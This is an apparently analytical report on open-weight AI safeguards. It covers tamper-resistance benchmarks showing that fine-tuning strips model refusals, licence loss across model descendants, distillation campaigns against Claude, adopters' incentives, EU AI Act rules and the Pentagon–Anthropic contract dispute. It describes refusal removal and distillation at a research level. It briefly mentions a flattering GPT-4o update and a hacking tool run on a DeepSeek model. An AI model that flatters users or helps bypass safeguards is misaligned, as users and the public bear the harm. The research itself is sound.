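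But the sample was small, came from early in the war and depended partly on what the coalition chose to share. Lack of skill also became a weaker excuse as the war went on. By 2018 the coalition had been fighting for three years and its own investigators had identified recurring mistakes, yet it was still relying on improvised strikes. Its leaders could have required pilots to check the no-strike list by radio. This would have taken very little training and no American technology, though the leaders would have had to accept that some targets would escape.

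## What remains of a model's safeguards after its weights are released

When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, people who download the model get whatever safeguards the developer trained into it. They don't get the employees who looked for misuse or the computers on which those employees could see it. The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen similarly had a list of protected sites but lacked the trained controllers who might have kept pilots away from them.

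### What comes with the download

The downloaded file includes the model's trained refusals, because the developer creates them by adjusting the same numbers that hold the model's skills. If the developer kept a dangerous subject out of the training data, every copy also starts out with little knowledge of it.

Outside filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but each user decides whether to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still think filters are worth publishing because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled wrongdoers and give other developers something to build on. Concordia AI and Z.ai produced the framework jointly. Z.ai releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that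 their risks are manageable.

Monitoring ends at the download. Repairs also become voluntary, because a corrected version helps only the people who switch to it.

Usage terms and documentation are text that the developer publishes with the weights. The main document is usually a model card, which describes what the model is for and how it performed in tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper based on 500 cards, argues that model cards often give later developers too little safety information, including which models a model was built from and what safety training it had. Even a good card describes only the original model, so it may be wrong about an altered copy.

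| Safeguard | In the downloaded file? | What happens to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Later training can weaken or remove them |
| Missing dangerous knowledge | Yes | Harder to undo, but a user can supply the information |
| Outside filters | No, though the developer may publish them separately | They work only if the user runs them |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | No | The original developer can't do either |
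| Usage terms | No, they accompany the file | Each later developer has to repeat them |
| Documentation | No, it accompanies the file | It may not fit altered copies |

Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which keeps most people from altering them. But one capable team can publish a copy without safeguards, and anyone can then download it. How well refusals hold up therefore depends on what the most skilled people willing to share their work can do.

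### A test of 21 models

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last, but each team has tended to test its own method differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for these methods. The University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, led the project.

The team altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using nine methods on each. Seven of the methods aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The other two were harmless retraining of the kind a company might do. For each combination of model and method, the team ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most damaging result.

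The researchers scored the altered models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for complying with harmful requests and giving specific, convincing answers. They counted a result only if the model stayed useful, which they defined as keeping at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model that had scored 45%, for example, needed at least 40.5% afterwards. Without this condition, the search sometimes produced models too damaged to give much useful help with harmful requests. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

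All 21 models failed. The most damaging change raised every model's score above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the largest in the main test, scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The unhardened version reached 0.88 in the worst case, and one of the better hardened versions reached 0.87. Another improved on this, at about 0.76, but the hardening had already cut its general test score from about 45% to 18%, a loss so large that few people would choose to use it.

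The team then applied seven published defences itself, each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Some did much better against a weakened attack that used a much smaller amount of harmful material and less training. One defence, after tuning, reduced a Qwen model's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences may therefore help against careless or half-hearted tampering, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

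The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the sample as 21 of the most popular models. That overstates their popularity, because the sample included research versions that few people use. It also included "base" models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A high score for a base model is weak evidence about the durability of refusals, because the model may have refused few requests to begin with.

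The study's models were also small. In a preliminary test of two larger ones, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 and a Qwen model with 32 billion scored 0.88, so size alone didn't protect them. The leading open-weight models are larger still. The score also measures only how convincing an answer is, and a convincing answer from a small model may not be correct enough to help anyone do harm. The study is therefore strong evidence that refusals can be removed, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models would be.

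Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, told the university that hosted models may share some of these weaknesses. Several providers let customers retrain a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues note can also override its safeguards. But the provider can inspect the customer's training material and close the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

### Damage from ordinary retraining

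An adopter can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Companies often retrain an open-weight model on their own documents so that it can answer questions about their products or write in their style. The training examples usually contain no harmful requests and therefore no refusals, and the retrained model may refuse harmful requests less often.

Hossain and colleagues found that harmless retraining made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of general ability. The unhardened Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after hostile changes. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the usual damage, because the researchers kept the worst of their 40 trials for harmless retraining too, and a company has no reason to look for the worst settings. In the earlier experiment by Shang and colleagues, training on mathematics similarly made a conventionally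 protected model easier to attack.

This kind of damage is easy to miss. A company that retrains a model for customer service will check whether it answers customers well, but may never test it with questions about weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard evaluations often fail to detect weakened safeguards. To keep the original protection, an adopter has to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, and needs someone who knows how to run them. Saad Hossain, who led the Waterloo study, wants governments to be more rigorous when they assess and buy models for health care and other public services.

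### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this harder. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, write that papers on defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

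The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to withhold. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes this as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". More than 100 people from 13 countries, including some from American and Chinese AI companies, contributed to this statement of research priorities.

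Filtering training data seems to work best when developers can leave out most of a scientific field. Casper and colleagues report that it has substantially reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. In one project, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it removed many harmless documents. It works less well for general habits, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding abusive language, because a model doesn't learn these from one identifiable body of text. The results also seem to depend on how developers do the filtering, since one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

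Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The timing of filtering also matters because, as Casper and colleagues explain, models learn most of what they know in the first and longest phase of training, and developers find it very hard to remove that knowledge later. This adds to the doubt about how much Moonshot's late filtering removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

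Tse and colleagues describe another limit of filtering. A model that never learned about a dangerous subject may still be able to use a document about it that the user provides. In that case, filtering protects only against users who can't find such a document.

Other methods are further from practical use. "Unlearning" is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, but it has often only hidden it. Some researchers have tried to confine sensitive abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer could hold back at release, but so far only on a small scale. Encryption could make a model run only with an authorised key, though nobody has shown this working for a frontier model.

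Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should alter an open-weight model as a skilled attacker might, then test it, and should treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access over a network, and Z.ai published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This order gives the developer a chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

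### Following the terms of use from copy to copy

Unlike refusals, usage terms can disappear without anyone attacking them, because they are lost whenever a later developer fails to repeat them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

In October 2025, the researchers collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories, which are pages with a model's files and description. They identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was made from, for instance by retraining, compression or merging several models. They also wrote software to recognise licences that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance, weapons or malware. In a test on 200 licences that the team had also classified by hand, 96% of the licences the software flagged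 contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them.

The study identified 1,916 source models, which carried use restrictions and had no known ancestor. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A model retrained from a source model is one step away, and a compressed version of that retrained model is two steps away.

The share of descendants that still visibly carried use restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve is:

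**share still showing restrictions = 0.5^(steps / 1.31)**

The curve raises one half to the power of the number of steps divided by 1.31, which gives about 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2% after seven. It fits the observations closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The main model families all showed large losses, though at different speeds.

### Copies that nobody can audit

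A copy that no longer shows restrictions may still have a clear licence that allows every use. An auditor can then compare it with the original and see that the terms have changed. Xu and colleagues therefore asked separately how many descendants had enough public information for anyone to judge which terms applied.

Only 38% did after one step. The share was at times above 50% between the second and fourth steps, then dropped to 26% after six and 9% after seven. The researchers call the point where it falls to 20% or less the "governance horizon", which in their data is seven steps.

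The 38% isn't directly comparable with the fitted curve's 59%. A copy that drops a restriction still counts as auditable if it has a clear licence, while a copy that repeats the restriction may not count if a model between it and the original has no licence. The two calculations also count descendants differently.

The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The horizon is also seven steps at a threshold of 10% and six at 30%, but only one at 40%, because most direct descendants already lack the necessary information. The exact length of the horizon therefore matters less than how much information is lost in the first step.

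Neither figure measures how models behave. A copy can lose its licence text and still refuse every harmful request it was trained to refuse, or keep a strict licence after someone has removed all its refusals. The legal duties may also continue without the text. So the 2% after seven steps is not the share of safety that survives, and it can't stand in for the proportion of a practice that adopters keep, which the earlier calculation of remaining harm uses. The records also come from one website at one time, so they can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

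### Why ordinary software does better

Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index, a public library of software, to find out whether sharing anything openly leads to the same loss. Programs there often depend on other programs, some of which use the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute derived software to share its source code on the same terms. The researchers scored each licence for strictness, from 1 for the GPL to 0 for licences that allow almost anything.

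For software packages, average strictness fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three steps. Visible restrictions on AI models, by contrast, kept shrinking towards zero. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a software package lists the packages it needs in a file that other programs can read. An AI model has no such built-in record, so each developer has to write down where it came from and what terms apply.

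The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The software figures measure only how strict licences are and exclude packages without an identifiable licence, while missing licences are a large part of the problem on Hugging Face. Software also lost about as much as AI models did at the first step, so the two differ only at later steps. The comparison does show that licence terms can at least partly survive open sharing.

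### Making developers declare their terms

Hugging Face could require better records. Xu and colleagues simulated two main approaches for repositories with missing terms. In one, the website copies the terms of an earlier model. In the other, every repository the rule reaches must declare its terms, and the website treats a repository as restricted if there are no terms to copy.

| Share of incomplete repositories the rule reaches | Average horizon if the website copies earlier terms | Average horizon with mandatory declarations |
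|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Copying does little at first because many lines of models have no earlier terms to copy. A model with unclear terms also makes its descendants' terms uncertain. Mandatory declarations solve both problems, but the horizon changes little until they cover most of the incomplete repositories. The averages for 75% are also unreliable, since the simulated results ranged from 7 or 8 steps to more than 30, depending on which repositories the rule covered.

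A declaration would make responsibility easier to trace, mostly in the first few steps from the original model, where most of the copies are. It could also produce false records, because an undocumented model would be treated as restricted when its maker may not have wanted that. Xu and colleagues also propose passing information about a model's origin automatically to its descendants, for example through signed records or a register kept by the website. These measures would not stop someone from running a copy privately.

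### Terms that vanish inside applications

Most people use open-weight models through applications, where licence terms can also disappear. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found 362,424 cases in which an application used a model and both licences were known. In 35.5% of these, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Licences written specially for AI, which often forbid particular uses, carried over least often. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with such licences kept the same type of licence.

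The 35.5% rate depends on what counts as a conflict. It was 3.2% under the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't cover the special terms of AI licences. The researchers looked for contradictions between licences but didn't check whether anyone had used an application for a forbidden purpose. They estimated that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence, which suggests many were due to carelessness.

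*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found that AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application 4.2% of the time. That is higher than the earlier study's figure, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't mean that developers improved. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its terms. Licences like the GPL survived the same step 39% of the time. Programmers have decades of experience with those licences and have tools that check them, though some may have chosen the GPL for reasons unrelated to the model.

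Developers may drop restrictions they find inconvenient, but they also neglect terms that take almost no effort to follow. The most permissive licences allow nearly any use, as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the product. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with such a licence didn't include its full text. When a model did come with the proper notices, fewer than 6% of applications passed them on. Habit and poor tools therefore probably explain much of the loss of licence terms, and more of it than resistance to safety rules does.

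Keeping the licence text would not guarantee that users obey it either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. In their 2026 follow-up, Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to use contracts or approve each user before the download. Both measures make the model less open but let the developer know who has it.

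### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer acquires a teacher model's abilities by training a student model on its answers, without downloading its weights. The student gets none of the teacher's filters or monitoring, and the answers come with no licence text unless the student's developer adds it.

Whether a student model learns to refuse depends largely on the questions the developer asks the teacher. If they are only about programming, the teacher will rarely refuse, and the student will see few refusals to imitate. This may be why Shang and colleagues, who used safety-related prompts, transferred refusals more successfully than Tang and Yen, who didn't. A developer can also delete any refusals before training, so they carry over mainly when someone sets out to transfer them.

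Safeguards are unlikely to transfer by accident, given what rivals have reportedly collected. In February, Anthropic complained about exchanges with Claude, attributing more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that the three companies were after Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude to write answers on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors, which would mean that it was using an American model to train a restriction it had chosen itself.

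The reported scale has since grown. In September 2026, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to the news digest ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic had in February, calling such copying the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of this is a dispute about business practice. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the first accusations in Fortune, placed them in a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

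In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. That might not be enough. A 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three campaigns that Anthropic described in February combined. The Shanghai researchers who trained an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1 used only 10,750 examples.

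Anthropic's account of the danger has also become more precise. In February it wrote that copied models were unlikely to "retain those safeguards", which implied that the copies had them to begin with. In October it wrote that copying lets developers acquire abilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". The October wording fits the evidence better because it implies that a student model's safety depends on its own developer's work.

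## Companies that build on open-weight models

A company that builds on an open-weight model has to supply most of the safeguards itself. The safety of its product therefore depends on what kind of company it is and which safeguards it has reason to add.

### Who builds on open weights

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Developers also shifted towards building on Chinese models, which were the base for 10% of new derivative models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

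Most of this growth came from Alibaba's Qwen family of models. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, and people were adding about 200 a day. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 derivatives.

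China's share of downloads depends heavily on which models a researcher includes. Lambert and Brand, who count only well-known developers, put it at 56%. Hugging Face (2026) puts it at 41% over the past year. An earlier count by MIT and Hugging Face, quoted by the think tank CEPA, put it at 17.1%, slightly ahead of the United States. The figures differ partly because about half of all downloads from Hugging Face are of models by individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country.

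Large companies and start-ups both use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) names DoorDash, Airbnb, Siemens and the coding company Cursor. It also mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools altogether in favour of DeepSeek's. A company that makes this switch is no longer subject to Anthropic's monitoring and usage policy.

### Why downloads don't measure use

Hugging Face counts every request for a model file as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model each time a programmer changes some code can add thousands of downloads, although nobody reads the model's answers. In February 2026, six small Qwen models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. A company that downloads a model once and then serves millions of customers with it adds only one download. Lambert and Brand still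 find that downloads rise and fall with other measures of adoption, so download counts track trends in adoption fairly well but are a poor measure of its scale.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers, can observe use directly. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. But customers still spent nearly three quarters of their money on closed models, paying roughly ten times as much per token as they did for open ones. They seem to be sending bulk work to cheap open models and keeping closed ones for tasks where quality matters more.

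Token counts give extra weight to AI agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. In November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the figures also leave out developers' own services, cloud platforms and companies' own servers. They probably miss much of the use by large companies.

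### Three companies in a congressional report

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) obtained documents and briefings from three American adopters. Their report has a political purpose, as the two Republican chairmen want Washington to support American open-weight models and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing from American networks. The subtitle of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is about China trying to get American companies "addicted". *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an earlier article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically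 driven.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the companies' answers, which are more useful than the chairmen's conclusions. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

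Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers part of a House report that names three companies using Chinese AI. The chairmen call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and three chosen examples can't show how common such use is. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny covers, the chairmen don't accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so the developers may not know who is using their models. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Developers probably want this requirement mainly for the revenue, but it would at least put them in touch with their biggest users.

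### What adopters add

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Mozilla and Columbia University, which both favour open AI, hosted the meeting. Companies have to add their own filters to an open model, and the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. The participants thought that where regulation is unsettled, companies often add safeguards mainly to protect their reputation.

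*Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, monitoring, repairs and safeguards against inappropriate content among the other responsibilities a company takes on when it runs a model itself. The company also often has no supplier who has promised to cover legal claims over the model's answers. Cooley advises clients to check the licence and the model's origin before deployment, have people review its output, scan any code it writes for flaws and plan for a change of model. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* similarly recommends keeping an inventory of models and their licences.

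Nearly all of this protects the company and its customers from errors, leaks and lawsuits. Cooley's checklist doesn't include a test of whether a stranger could use the product to plan an attack. The three companies' disclosures fit the same pattern. Airbnb keeps its models on American servers, which substantially reduces the risk of customer data going directly to China, and DoorDash has a process for approving models.

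This evidence is too thin to confirm that companies protect themselves more readily than they protect outsiders, though it suggests they do. Cooley writes for clients who want to avoid legal trouble, and its advice doesn't show what those clients do. The committees asked mainly about the models' origin, training and data, so the companies had little reason to describe other safeguards. Researchers could test the conclusion properly by asking a broad sample of adopters what they block, what they test before launch and who responds to alarms, and then checking the answers against their systems.

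Checking a model's origin can matter for safety. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A company that tested such a model only on ordinary programming tasks would miss this. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list.

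But a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for a safety test. The Llama models whose refusals failed in the Waterloo study were American. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of altered copies on Hugging Face, traces 57% of them to Western models and 38% to Chinese ones. About half of the new copies in recent quarters were made from Chinese models, apparently because Qwen is so widely used. A company that obeys a ban on Chinese models could therefore still use a model whose safeguards are just as easy to remove.

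### From download to product

Suppose that a travel company downloads an open-weight model and turns it into an assistant that answers guests' questions and can issue refunds.

| Stage | Safety practice | Who can carry it out | Who has a reason to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Comparing published safety tests; checking origin and licence | The company, if the developer has published enough | The company, since replacing a model later may take months |
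| Retraining it on old support cases | Removing personal details | The company | The company, because of privacy law |
| Retraining it on old support cases | Repeating tests for dangerous help | The company, if it has the skill | Mostly outsiders |
| Connecting it to bookings | Capping refunds; asking staff to approve large ones | The company | The company, whose money is at stake |
| Adding filters | Blocking abuse and wrong advice | The company or a hired host | The company |
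| Adding filters | Blocking help with weapons or hacking | The company or a hired host | Mostly outsiders |
| Launching | Starting with a small group of guests | The company | The company |
| Running it | Watching for fraud and closing accounts | The company or a hired host | The company |
| Repairing faults | Releasing a corrected model | The developer | The developer, for its reputation |
| Repairing faults | Installing the correction | The company or a hired host | The company, if it notices the fault |

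The travel company can carry out most of these practices and has a selfish reason for most of them. The exceptions are the tests and filters for severe misuse. Skipping them may do little harm, because an attacker who wants help with hacking can download the original model and remove its refusals in private instead of tricking a travel assistant. The model's developer therefore has to provide most of the protection against severe misuse before releasing the weights.

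This reasoning fails when an adopter makes the model more capable. Anysphere trained Moonshot's model further to improve its coding, which may also have made it better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Any tests Moonshot ran on the original model don't cover the modified version. Anysphere is acting more like a frontier developer than a travel company, and it is best placed to repeat those tests.

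A company can also pay a host to run an open-weight model. The host can monitor use much as the developer of a closed model can. But several hosts often offer the same model, so a customer turned away by one can try another. The number of such hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 over the year.

### Why a large adopter may be safer than the developer

Airbnb can test how Qwen handles an angry guest with a cancelled booking, which Alibaba can't know. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about hospitals and email. An adopter can give the model one narrow job, connect it only to the data it needs and have staff handle the difficult cases.

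Large adopters also answer to people who can punish them for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could bring a claim against the airline without knowing who had built the underlying model.

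An adopter with its own copy of a model also decides when to change it. OpenAI's customers received the flattering version of GPT-4o without asking for it, whereas a company running its own model could have tested such an update and declined it. That company would also have to find faults and install fixes itself. DoorDash told the committees that it could move away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. A serious fault in an embedded model could therefore remain in use for months if the model had to be replaced.

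Some developers also have low safety standards themselves. The 2026 AI Safety Index gave Alibaba, which develops Qwen, an F for risk assessment, so a company that properly tests a product built on Qwen may well be more careful than Alibaba. This testing makes the product safer for the company's customers, but it can't do much to protect people whom other users of Qwen might harm.

### Small firms and people without names

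Safety work has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that proper testing and monitoring cost $500,000 a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 50% for one that takes in $1 million. Venture capitalists quoted by CEPA estimate that up to 80% of American AI start-ups rely on Chinese open-weight models. This is a guess, but even a much lower share would include many companies without safety staff.

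Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks large companies are no better. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will, "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. His claim is too sweeping, since Airbnb chose an arrangement that protects its customers' data, but it is more plausible for safeguards that benefit someone other than the company.

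Anonymous users have no customers or reputation to lose. The chairmen cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool was Chinese, but that doesn't identify the attacker.

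More care at Airbnb would reduce the number of guests who get bad advice. It would have done nothing for the Korean banks.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give an indicative test:

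**computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model**

If the company doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A company whose modification exceeds the limit for ordinary models has to document the modification and the data it used, but not the whole model.

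Few adopters will come close to the limit. The computing power needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the original developer used 30 trillion tokens, the limit would be 10 trillion. An adopter that retrained the model on 250,000 support cases a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would need about 110 years to collect that much text. A company that trains a base model as intensively as some coding companies do could reach the limit much sooner.

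The test measures how much computing power a modification uses, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A company that spends heavily to teach a model Portuguese might become a provider, while someone who removes a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars does not, because that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

According to Cooley, the Act also exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from supplying certain technical documentation and certain information to companies that build on the models, although providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. For other open models, it removes a duty to pass on information that adopters would need to test their own products well.

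Other duties depend on what the product does. A company that offers a chatbot in the EU must generally make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, such as assessing job or loan applicants. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or puts a general system to such a use takes on the provider's duties for that system. Organisations that only deploy a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

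In the United States, the state laws on frontier developers don't cover an ordinary company that adapts a model. The company is still subject to laws on privacy, data breaches and consumer protection, which mostly reinforce the care it already takes with its customers. Cooley adds that, according to recent reporting, the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models leave out open-weight models.

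### What platforms and insurers require

Hugging Face can remove models that break its rules, and it lets publishers require users to identify themselves or request approval before downloading a model. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. But Hugging Face also hosted the altered copies in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, so its rules or their enforcement still allow many models without refusals. Removing one copy also achieves little if other users have already published duplicates.

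Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when a customer's product causes a loss. They could make cover depend on testing and monitoring, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. They can also decline the risk: since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company without cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, which gives it a good reason to prevent them, but not to prevent an attack that nobody will trace back to its product.

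## Armed forces that buy commercial AI

A company that downloads an open-weight model can ignore the developer's wishes, but a customer that wants the newest closed model has to agree terms with its supplier. A powerful customer may be able to dictate those terms. In 2026 the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic's products, after the company had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

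### What the Pentagon asked for

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until about 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language allows the military to use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

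Hegseth also made the 30-day deadline for deploying new models a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Laboratories use "alignment" to mean how reliably a model follows human values and intentions. The Navy's 2026 strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement.

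The judgement is reasonable for some uses. If a model writes a poor summary of a meeting, somebody will probably notice and little harm will follow. But Hegseth applied the same rule to everything from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects were deploying AI. In the memorandum, he asked for measures of how much AI was used and how it affected missions, but not for a comparable count of errors or accidents.

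### What Anthropic could still control

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The fullest account of this arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

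| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model refuses some requests | Anthropic tailored the model to national security users |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes step in | Software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't step in |
| Usage policy | The full list of forbidden uses | A shorter list, which always banned two uses |
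| Control after delivery | Anthropic can change or withdraw the hosted model | Anthropic can't view, alter or shut down the model |

Anthropic had therefore given up most of the advantages of a hosted model long before the dispute. It couldn't read the Pentagon's requests and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. In these respects Claude Gov was closer to a downloaded model, though Anthropic could still decide whether to supply the next version.

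The shorter list allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could find, select and attack a target by itself. The Pentagon tolerated both bans for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

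### The refusal and the two designations

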